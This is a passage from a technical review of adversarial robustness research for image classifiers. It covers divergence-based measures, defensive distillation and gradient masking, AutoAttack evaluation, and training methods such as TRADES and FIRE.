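| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

With a small budget, about half of the successful attacks on the standard network barely move the copies. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, almost none do. Crawford and her co-authors conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features, and that PGD favours features once the budget is large enough. Their explanation is that predictive features shape the loss during training, so the gradients that PGD follows tend to point towards them.

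These percentages are shares of successful attacks, and attacks at 1/255 seldom succeed. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives an upper limit on the number of low-scoring examples per 100 test images. With the 0.05 cut-off, this limit rises from 17 at 1/255 to 31 at 3/255, then falls to 10 at 5/255 and 0.1 at 8/255.

The fall reflects a change in which examples PGD produces, not a drop in the number of bugs. Any change to an image allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the number of images with a bug nearby can only stay the same or grow. Nakkiran found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at 8/255 by searching for them directly. The 0.1 per cent figure therefore describes PGD at that budget and is very weak evidence of how many bugs the network has.

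The same problem complicates the comparison with adversarial training. A budget of 8/255 is far more than PGD needs against the standard network but only moderately effective against the adversarially trained one, so it makes more sense to compare budgets at which the two networks have similar robust accuracy. At 1/255, the standard network has 66.5 per cent robust accuracy, and 51.4 per cent of successful attacks on it score below 0.05. That is about twice the 26.1 per cent for the adversarially trained network at 8/255, where its robust accuracy is 61.6 per cent. The order reverses when both networks are attacked at 8/255, because the standard network's share is then only 0.1 per cent, which seems to suggest that adversarial training creates bugs.

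On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the difference is larger. The standard ResNet-18 has a share of 22.3 per cent at 3/255, while the adversarially trained one has at most 5.2 per cent at any budget tested. So adversarial training probably protects against bugs as well as features, although matching on robust accuracy is a rough way to compare.

The row for 32/255 deserves little weight, because at around that size a person can no longer make out the class, and the attack may just be damaging the picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that even 16/255 can produce apparent transfer, because heavy distortion lowers accuracy in many networks at once. They recommend either a budget of 4/255 or counting only cases where the second network gives the attacker's chosen label. $JS_\Delta$ does not check for the chosen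 label. It rises when the copies' output moves in any direction, so an attack aimed at "dog" can still score high if the copies answer "truck".

### Flat minima and robust datasets

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. It looks for weights w at which the loss stays low under any small change v to them:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v,x,y)\Big]$$

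*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM alone improves robust accuracy without the usual loss of clean accuracy. Crawford and her co-authors attribute to the same paper the explanation that SAM encourages robust features, but their results are evidence against that explanation.

On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent and cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 from 51.4 to 9.2 per cent. On SVHN at 3/255, that share fell from 22.3 per cent to zero. A further test measured the smallest perturbation that fools the network when the attack follows the copies' gradients, which should force the attack to use shared features. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.013 per pixel value with or without SAM, and 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. SAM seems to remove many bugs but leave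 the features as fragile as before. It also helps only at small budgets, since robust accuracy at 5/255 is 0.7 per cent with or without it.

The size of the SAM effect depends on the cut-off. At 1/255, the low-scoring share falls by a factor of 46 with a cut-off of 0.01, but only by a factor of 2.3 (from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent) with a cut-off of 0.10. Many attacks on the SAM network therefore still move the copies only slightly. One could describe this result either as fewer bugs or as mostly the same bugs with a slightly larger effect on the copies.

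They also used the score to study a puzzle about "robust datasets". Ilyas and his co-authors built one by altering random images until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of each resembled that of a chosen training image, then giving each altered image the chosen image's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found much less robustness under AutoAttack and questioned whether robust features are enough to make a network robust.

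In Crawford and her co-authors' replication, the network trained on the robust dataset had 42.2 per cent robust accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 83.2 and 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. The researchers conclude that non-robust features had returned, because only 6.4 per cent of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05. This counts against the explanation that the gap came from bugs, with the dataset teaching robust features but giving no protection against blind spots. As further evidence, they used the new network to build another dataset in the same way, and its images resembled those made with an ordinary network.

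The images are suggestive, but the 6.4 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD at 8/255 produces few low scores on the standard network too. At 3/255, where the gap in robust accuracy is already 41 points, 27.8 per cent of successful attacks score below 0.05 and 40.3 per cent score below 0.10. Bugs may well account for part of the gap at 3/255.

### Features, or only transfer?

$JS_\Delta$ directly measures how far a perturbation made for one network moves the average output of four others. Treating it as a measure of feature use requires assuming that retrained copies share the features of the data and little else.

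When Crawford and her co-authors trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples built not to transfer, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 62.0 to 11.3 per cent for random targets and from 33.4 to 7.8 per cent for next-class targets, which is about chance or below. Such examples also usually reverted to their original label under the flips, crops and colour shifts used in training, while ordinary PGD examples did not.

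Both tests compare extremes. The augmentation test compared ordinary PGD examples, which transfer readily at the budget it used (16/255), with examples designed not to affect the copies. Neither test shows that anything changes at a score of 0.05 or 0.10, or that the low-scoring examples PGD finds at 1/255 behave like the purpose-built ones. The researchers think bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. Grouping the low-scoring PGD examples by score and repeating the augmentation test on each group would be a fairly easy way to find out.

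In the two-animal example above, a score of 0.05 corresponds to moving about 2.6 percentage points of probability from cat to dog. This assumes that JS is the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The paper's wording indicates the distance, although its notation is more often used for the divergence. If JS is the divergence, the same score would correspond to a shift of about 14 points.

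The small size of the ensemble also affects the score. If the strong attack fools one copy out of four and doesn't affect the others, the score is 0.32, far above every cut-off. With one copy fooled out of 20, it would be 0.08. With four copies, the score is therefore low only if the attack fools none of them. An example that fools a fifth of all retrained networks has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of fooling none of the four, and could then be mistaken for a bug.

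A high score can also be misleading, because the copies are trained on the same images and may make the same mistakes about them. Nakkiran gives an example in which a network has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some pixel noise and 10 per cent of labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, yet a network that had fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. He argues that this data has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. If retrained copies overfit the same wrong labels in similar ways, attacks might transfer between them and score highly without using any feature of the data.

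The copies also share a training method. Li and colleagues trained networks on a version of Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) that contained only non-robust features. Supervised training on these images gave 0.645 times the accuracy of training on the originals. The ratio was 0.141 for a network trained to restore noisy images and 0.074 for one trained to match altered versions of the same picture. For images with only robust features, the ratios were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775, in the same order. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one training method than real properties of the images. If so, $JS_\Delta$ may be detecting shortcuts that supervised networks share.

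*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation of why attacks transfer between models. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one also affects others. In synthetic tests, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the arrangement of features in different models became more similar. The data still matters, because correlations in it help determine that arrangement. Under this explanation, though, an attack can transfer by exploiting overlaps between features, without a separate feature that is both useful and fragile.

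The evidence that adversarially trained networks share features is mixed. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that robust networks agree less with each other on ordinary images as their robustness increases, but agree more on images rebuilt to contain only the features that one network uses. This supports the idea that robust networks rely on similar features, but it also suggests that their outputs are a noisier way to detect those features. Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer well between robust classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between a robust and a standard network with the same architecture. Part of the drop in low scores after adversarial training could therefore come from robust networks sharing more weaknesses, instead of each having fewer of its own.

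No other group appears to have repeated the $JS_\Delta$ measurements. A useful replication would train some copies on separate halves of the data and others by a different method. If PGD examples still scored highly on those copies, shared overfitting and shortcuts from supervised training would be much less plausible explanations for the high scores.

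## Can the largest divergence near an input score a model's robustness?

Yu and colleagues score a model by the largest output divergence that any permitted change to an image can cause. Write P(x) for the output on image x and S for the set of changes within the budget. Their score is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x+\delta)\big)}$$

If the classifier's output changes little near an input, the maximum divergence is small and the score is high. If the strong attack's output r gives the largest divergence near the clean cat, the maximum is 3.24 and the score is 0.31. If the weak attack's output q gives the largest divergence instead, the score is 2.18.

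The search for the maximum uses gradient ascent and works like PGD, with the KL divergence in place of the loss. It has to start slightly away from the clean image because the gradient is zero at the image itself, where the divergence has its lowest possible value, zero.

The idea came from plots by Yu and colleagues of how far the true class's logit exceeds the largest other logit as an image changes in two directions. The plots had sharp peaks and steep slopes for ordinary networks. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the surface stayed flat until the change reached about 0.3 per pixel, the largest change allowed in its training.

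They then compared the score with accuracy under 30 steps of PGD. On MNIST, a small network called LeNet scored 93.8 with no defence, 264.7 with an early form of adversarial training and 958.4 with the PGD-based form. Its accuracy under attack was 2.8, 51.8 and 92.3 per cent. These are the CIFAR-10 scores at a budget of 8/255, with the PGD accuracy in brackets:

| Network | No defence | Gradient regularization | Adversarial training |
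|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 58.3 (0.0%) | 86.5 (16.0%) | 182.6 (39.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 67.9 (0.0%) | 77.8 (18.7%) | 162.7 (44.3%) |
| DenseNet | 59.1 (0.1%) | 77.9 (18.6%) | 142.4 (39.1%) |

Gradient regularization penalizes a network during training if its loss changes steeply with the input. The score rises with the accuracy in every row, but not within a column. Among the adversarially trained networks, ResNet18 has the highest accuracy but ConvNet has the highest score. Among the regularized networks, ConvNet has the highest score and the lowest accuracy. So the score separates a good defence from a poor one, but these results give little reason to use it to rank networks with the same defence.

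Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either. On ImageNet an undefended network scored about 170,000.

### The distillation case

The score seemed most useful where PGD misjudged robustness. Yu and colleagues applied two defences, defensive distillation and gradient inhibition, to the CIFAR-10 ConvNet. They attacked it with 30 steps of PGD and then with 30 steps using the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

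| Defence | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Carlini–Wagner loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
| Gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| Adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

The second attack shows that distillation gave no protection, although it did better than adversarial training against PGD. The score places the distilled network next to the undefended one, and on MNIST below it, at 70.5 against 89.8.

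Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already explained, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, why this defence seems to work. Distillation trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then uses that network's outputs as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. The second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual to make up for the division, but it is then used at a temperature of 1, where the logits are no longer reduced. At T = 100, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

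Large logits stop an attack that relies on the softmax. For an image with true label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every term is close to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would not be a problem if the computer could represent it. But multiplying the clean cat's logits by 100 increases the gap between cat and dog to 242. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller exponential rounds to exactly zero when the gap exceeds about 103. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

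Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. With two smaller changes, their attack produced the intended wrong label on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, up from 0.45 per cent for the original attack, and changed 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network any harder to fool. In another 2016 paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they also conclude that distillation does not remove adversarial examples.

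### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes a label, so robust accuracy under a perfect attack stays the same. Every divergence changes, and the changes can even reverse the order of two attacks. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean cat, clean output first, for the weak attack, the strong attack and an attack that leaves the label as cat with the output (0.45, 0.28, 0.27):

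| Logits | Weak attack, q | Label stays cat | Strong attack, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 100 | 10.5 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 388 |
| Unchanged | 0.459 | 0.472 | 3.24 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.000055 | 0.000092 | 0.00033 |

Two approximations explain the pattern. Let z′ be the logits of the altered image, y the class predicted for the clean one, and d the change in the logits. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac1T\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\ne y} z'_i - z'_y\Big)\ \text{ for small } T, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(d)\ \text{ for large } T$$

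where Var(d) is the variance of the logit changes across the classes. At a low temperature the divergence registers only attacks that change the label, and grows with the wrong class's lead. At a high one it measures how unevenly the logits moved, whether or not the label changed.

Yu and colleagues tested this by scaling the last layer's weights and biases. Here they used the ordinary softmax output, which isn't what they used for the scores above:

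| Network | Original | Logits × 100 | Logits ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, no defence | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,677.8 |
| ConvNet, adversarial training | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443 |
| ResNet18, no defence | 0.963 | 0.0097 | 3,178.8 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 17.11 | 0.158 | 128,089 |

Dividing the undefended ConvNet's logits by 100 raises its score to 42 times the original score of the adversarially trained ConvNet, but makes no image harder to attack. The sizes of the score changes fit the approximations fairly well. The adversarially trained ConvNet's score rises by a factor of about 9,500 when its logits shrink, close to 100², and three of the four scores fall by a factor of 80 to 108 when the logits grow. The adversarially trained ConvNet's score falls by only a factor of 7. ResNet18 had similar robust accuracy after the same training, so the most likely explanation is that the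 search stalled on many of the ConvNet's images.

### Normalizing without a softmax

Their remedy replaces the softmax. It divides an image's logits F by the largest absolute value among them, adds 1 to each, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\tilde F_i = \frac{F_i}{\max_j |F_j|} + 1, \qquad P_i = \frac{\tilde F_i}{\sum_j \tilde F_j}$$

The clean cat's logits of (3.81, 1.39, 0) become (2, 1.36, 1) and then (0.458, 0.313, 0.229). Multiplying the logits by 100 first gives the same result, because the division removes the factor. With this output, the undefended ConvNet scores 58.3 originally, 59.5 with its logits multiplied by 100 and 57.9 with them divided by 100. The adversarially trained one scores 182.5, 183.1 and 177.4 in the same three cases.

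In exact arithmetic these scores wouldn't change, so the differences come from the search. The largest is 11 per cent, for the adversarially trained ResNet18, whose score falls from 193.0 to 172.5. The scores differ more between the paper's tables. The undefended ResNet18 scores 67.9 in the comparison with accuracy and 110.9 in the scaling test, and the adversarially trained one scores 162.7 and 193.0. Yu and colleagues don't explain this. They may have trained the networks twice, but the difference of 43 between the two undefended scores is more than four times the difference between the undefended and gradient-regularized ResNet18.

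The new output also loses the softmax's invariance to adding a constant to every logit, because the constant changes the largest absolute value. For example, with logits of (3.81, 1.39, 0) for the clean cat and (0.69, 4.57, 0) for the strong attack, the normalized divergence is 0.083 and the score is 12. Adding 100 to every logit makes the clean output (0.337, 0.333, 0.331) and the attacked output almost identical to it, which raises the score to about 12,900. Anyone can do this by adding 100 to each bias in the last layer, without changing any softmax probability, label or adversarial example.

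Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a constant that large, so this probably had little effect on the published scores. Still, the score depends on more than the classifier's decisions. Subtracting the mean logit before dividing would solve the problem.

Normalizing also discards the overall scale of the logits, and this loss is harder to repair. Because each image has its own divisor, an attack that halves every logit of the clean cat image has a normalized divergence of zero, even though it lowers the softmax probability of cat from 0.90 to 0.69.

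### Saturation

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, show that inputs with the same saturated softmax output can have very different logits. They altered a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as an arctic fox with 0.99 confidence to make three versions that it classified as a radio. All three had a confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set had a logit above about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23.

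Their proof is for a computer that can't represent any difference smaller than some δ. Once the top probability exceeds 1 − δ, it rounds to 1 and the others round to 0. Raising the top logit further leaves the output at exactly (1, 0, …, 0).

In the follow-up *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples over 100 steps of two attacks. Mean confidence reached nearly 100 per cent within a few steps, while the top logit kept rising. The 2018 examples had no limit on the size of the change to the input, so attacks with a budget of 8/255 may not produce logits in the thousands, but confidence saturates at much lower logits.

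The maximum-KL score depends on which of the two outputs is saturated. When only the attacked output is saturated, KL with the clean output as the first argument keeps growing, as long as the software computes it from logits. If the software uses rounded probabilities instead, it has to divide by zero or substitute an arbitrary small number.

A saturated clean output does more damage, because the search starts there. If p is the clean output and q the current one, the gradient that the search follows is

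$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When both outputs are (1, 0, 0), this is zero, so the search doesn't move and returns a maximum of zero or close to it. The resulting score is very large or infinite. For the clean cat with its logits multiplied by 100, however, the strong attack alone shows that the true maximum is at least 388, so the true score is at most 0.0026.

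Gradient ascent can underestimate the largest divergence but never overestimate it. The score is the inverse of this estimate, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes the same criticism of CLEVER, another attack-free score, which estimates a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model. A security guarantee needs an actual lower bound, and Goodfellow objects that CLEVER only estimates one.

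For a confident network, KL from the clean output is also nearly the same as the cross-entropy loss for the predicted label, so the softmax version of the score has the same weakness as PGD. Yu and colleagues avoided this weakness in the distillation case because their normalization has no exponential to saturate. They introduced the normalization to remove the scale, but preventing the gradients from vanishing may well have mattered more.

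### How researchers test robustness now

These comparisons date from 2019, and attacks have improved since. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein also ran 100 steps of PGD on one defended CIFAR-10 network after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With a divisor of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a larger number was enough to make PGD much more effective.

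They also designed a loss that ignores both scale and added constants, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{w - z_y}{a - c}$$

Here w is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and a and c are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For the clean cat the ratio is −2.42/3.81, or −0.64, and multiplying the logits by 100 or adding 100 to each doesn't change it. The ratio becomes positive only when the classifier predicts the wrong label.

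AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a targeted form of this ratio. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defended models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

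| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

The second row shows the same pattern as the distillation result, but with a newer defence. The PGD version with the ratio loss was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points worse. AutoAttack therefore uses actual adversarial examples to detect the kind of failure that made the maximum-KL score attractive in 2019. RobustBench's entries, as Bunzel describes them, record clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack but no divergence.

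Saturation still causes trouble in newer applications. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks trained on voting data, which often gave outputs of exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1]. The gradients were zero and the networks looked more robust than they were, until the researchers switched to a modified ratio loss. (The original needs a third logit, which a network with two classes doesn't have.)

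A result labelled "AutoAttack" may come from a reduced version of the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and omits the FAB attack. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, call it a minimal test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats an older checklist that also includes attacks adapted to the particular defence and evidence that the attacks have converged. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still find evaluations inconsistent, partly because researchers use unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks attack implementations.

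Some checks on PGD also apply to the maximum-KL score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.5 as a sure sign that something is blocking the gradients. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, leaving the classifier no information to tell images apart. A researcher computing the score could likewise calculate the divergence for every adversarial example from AutoAttack. If any of these divergences is larger than the one the search found, the search has failed to find the maximum, and the larger value is a better estimate.

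Even a perfect search would find only the worst point near an image, as robust accuracy does. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, instead measure the share of randomly perturbed copies that keep the label. An image where 1 per cent of the neighbourhood is misclassified and one where 99 per cent is are equally non-robust by the usual count, but random noise will rarely fool the classifier on the first and nearly always on the second. For two classes, with h the gap between the logits and σ the size of the noise, their estimate of the share is

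$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Scaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom equally, and an added constant cancels in the gap, so this measure has neither of the problems above. Han and colleagues also found that the softmax probability is a poor substitute for it. They recommend average-case measures for understanding and debugging models, and worst-case ones for security.

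### A classifier that ignores its input

Like the robust ratio, the score rewards a network that gives the same output for every image. Such a network has a maximum divergence of zero and an infinite score, but it classifies only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A better search or a different logit scale wouldn't change its score, because its output never changes.

A network can benefit without being constant. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its clean accuracy was 88.96 per cent at every setting. Under one word-level attack, its accuracy was 20.4 per cent at the normal temperature, 59.3 per cent at a very low one and 25.2 per cent at a very high one. Most of the gains disappeared once the attacker readjusted the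 temperature.

At the high temperature, the average confidence was 50.00007 per cent on clean reviews and 50.00004 per cent on attacked ones. If an attack flips the label between two outputs like these, the KL divergence is about 2 × 10⁻¹². A classifier that misclassifies three in four attacked reviews would then score around 400 billion. At the low temperature, the true score would fall because the divergences grow, but a search might stall and still report a high score.

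Normalizing the scale can expose a classifier like this one, whose output only looks constant. Subtracting the mean logit and dividing by the largest remaining value restores the tiny differences between logits to an ordinary size, along with the changes an attack makes to them. Normalizing can't expose a network whose output really is constant, or one that has become more stable by discarding useful details. Yu and colleagues' tables of scores don't list clean accuracies, so a reader can't tell how much accuracy a network lost in becoming more stable.

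One could instead measure the divergence from the true label, which gives the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial training tries to minimize the largest value of this loss near each training image. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on every image, much higher than that of a network that is confidently right throughout the neighbourhood. The loss still depends on temperature, and a high average could mean either that the network is easy to attack or that it was already wrong about the clean images.

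## Does training a model to keep the divergence small make it robust?

Training a model to keep the divergence small can make it robust if the training searches hard for the input changes that move the output most and also rewards correct answers on clean images. Without that reward, a network could bring the divergence to zero by ignoring its input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known method of this kind.

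### TRADES

TRADES starts from a way of splitting the errors. If an attacked image ends up with a wrong label, either the network already misclassified the clean image, or it got the clean image right but a permitted change carried the image across the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the top. The robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy, is therefore a sum:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

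On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network classified 84.92 per cent of clean images correctly and 56.61 per cent after 20 steps of PGD, so its clean error was 15.1 per cent and its boundary error was 28.3 per cent. A network with ordinary adversarial training classified 87.30 and 47.04 per cent correctly, so its clean error was 12.7 per cent and its boundary error was 40.3 per cent. TRADES had a clean error 2.4 points higher and a boundary error 12 points lower.

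A count of errors has no useful gradient, so training replaces each part with a smooth quantity. Cross-entropy stands in for the clean error, and the largest output divergence near the image stands in for the boundary error:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log P_y(x) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The weight β sets how much the divergence counts. Zhang and colleagues call it 1/λ and write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two outputs. This differs from KL only by the entropy of the clean output, which doesn't depend on δ, so the search for δ is the same. Ordinary adversarial training compares the attacked output with the true label, whereas the TRADES penalty compares it with the clean output, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images.

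On CIFAR-10, each training step shifts the image by a tiny random amount, takes ten PGD steps to increase the KL divergence, and then updates the weights. If the true maximum divergence for the clean cat image stayed below 0.402, no allowed perturbation could change its label. Training doesn't guarantee this, because ten steps may miss the maximum, and the loss is an average over images, so it can be low even when the divergence for one image is high.

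In the running example, if the weak attack's output q is the worst that an attacker can reach, the loss on the cat is 0.105 + 0.459β. A network that always gives all three classes equal probability has a loss of 1.10 at any β. The cat network has a lower loss at β = 1 (0.56) but a higher one at β = 6 (2.86), and the two losses are equal at a β of about 2.2. Real networks can do better than either, but the penalty still pushes them towards a constant output. Picot and colleagues warn that a very large weight makes the output nearly independent of the image.

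Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, where the task is easier, clean accuracy hardly changes.

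It is less clear whether robust training has to lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it does. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of length ε and label them alternately 0 and 1. The best classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point lies within ε of the other label, so an attack can succeed at every point. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong on half the points, but no attack can increase its error. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, also prove a conflict in a simple setting, and argue that it arises because robust classifiers learn different features from standard ones. Zhang and colleagues' example is a poor model of CIFAR-10, though, because training images with different labels are much further apart than the usual attack budget.

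### A Fisher–Rao penalty

FIRE, the training method of Picot and her co-authors, keeps the structure of TRADES and replaces KL with the squared Fisher–Rao distance, both in the penalty and in the search. They trained each method five times and tested with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, robust (%) | FIRE, clean (%) | FIRE, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.27 | 94.27 | 99.22 | 94.44 |
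| CIFAR-10 | 85.84 | 50.47 | 85.98 | 51.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.62 | 25.89 | 61.03 | 26.42 |

FIRE also trained faster, taking 11 hours on CIFAR-10 against nearly 14 for TRADES.

I would not read much into the CIFAR-10 lead.

In a second comparison, Picot and her co-authors retrained TRADES with other settings and got 84.79 per cent clean accuracy and 52.12 per cent robust accuracy. In this comparison, TRADES is more robust than FIRE but less accurate on clean images. The average of clean and robust accuracy is 68.45 per cent for TRADES (standard deviation 0.12) and 68.72 per cent for FIRE (standard deviation 0.22).

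The penalties also had different weights, 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES. For small changes, squared Fisher–Rao distance is about twice KL, so FIRE penalized them about four times as heavily. For the extreme outputs, the factor is only 1.7 because KL grows faster there. A heavier penalty normally lowers clean accuracy, and FIRE's didn't, so the weight probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But testing each method at only one weight can't separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the penalty's strength.

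Picot and her co-authors also have a theoretical argument for FIRE. They plotted every achievable pair of clean and robust accuracy for a two-dimensional problem with Gaussian classes. As the weight varied, FIRE reached all the best compromises, while TRADES missed a range of them, including the one with the highest average of the two accuracies. They plotted only one case, with randomly drawn parameters, which is weak evidence for a claim about deep networks.

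### Splitting KL into two parts

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keep KL but take its gradient apart. Let p be the clean output and q the attacked one, and let $a_{jk}$ and $b_{jk}$ be the gaps between the logits of classes j and k on the clean and attacked images. The derivatives of KL(p‖q) with respect to the logits of class j are

$$\text{attacked image: } q_j - p_j, \qquad \text{clean image: } \sum_k p_j p_k\,(a_{jk}-b_{jk})$$

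The clean-image formula follows from differentiating the softmax, which gives $p_j\big(\log(p_j/q_j) - \mathrm{KL}\big)$. KL is itself the p-weighted average of the log ratios, and the difference between two log ratios is $a_{jk}-b_{jk}$. A different loss has exactly the same gradients:

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\,(a_{jk}-b_{jk})^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j\log q_j$$

as long as the squared part updates only the clean logits, the cross-entropy part updates only the attacked logits, and training treats the weights $p_jp_k$ as constants.

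A weakness of this form of the loss is that its weights come from the network's output on a single image, which may be wrong. For the cat photograph with output (0.0002, 0.9898, 0.01), the gap between dog and truck gets a weight of 0.0099, while the gap between cat and dog, which matters most for correcting the mistake, gets 0.0002. Cui and colleagues therefore replace p in the weights with the arithmetic class centroid, which is the average output over all training images with the same true label. For the four example cats, the centroid is (0.595, 0.382, 0.023), and the weight on the cat–dog gap rises to 0.227. They also let the squared part of the loss update the attacked logits.

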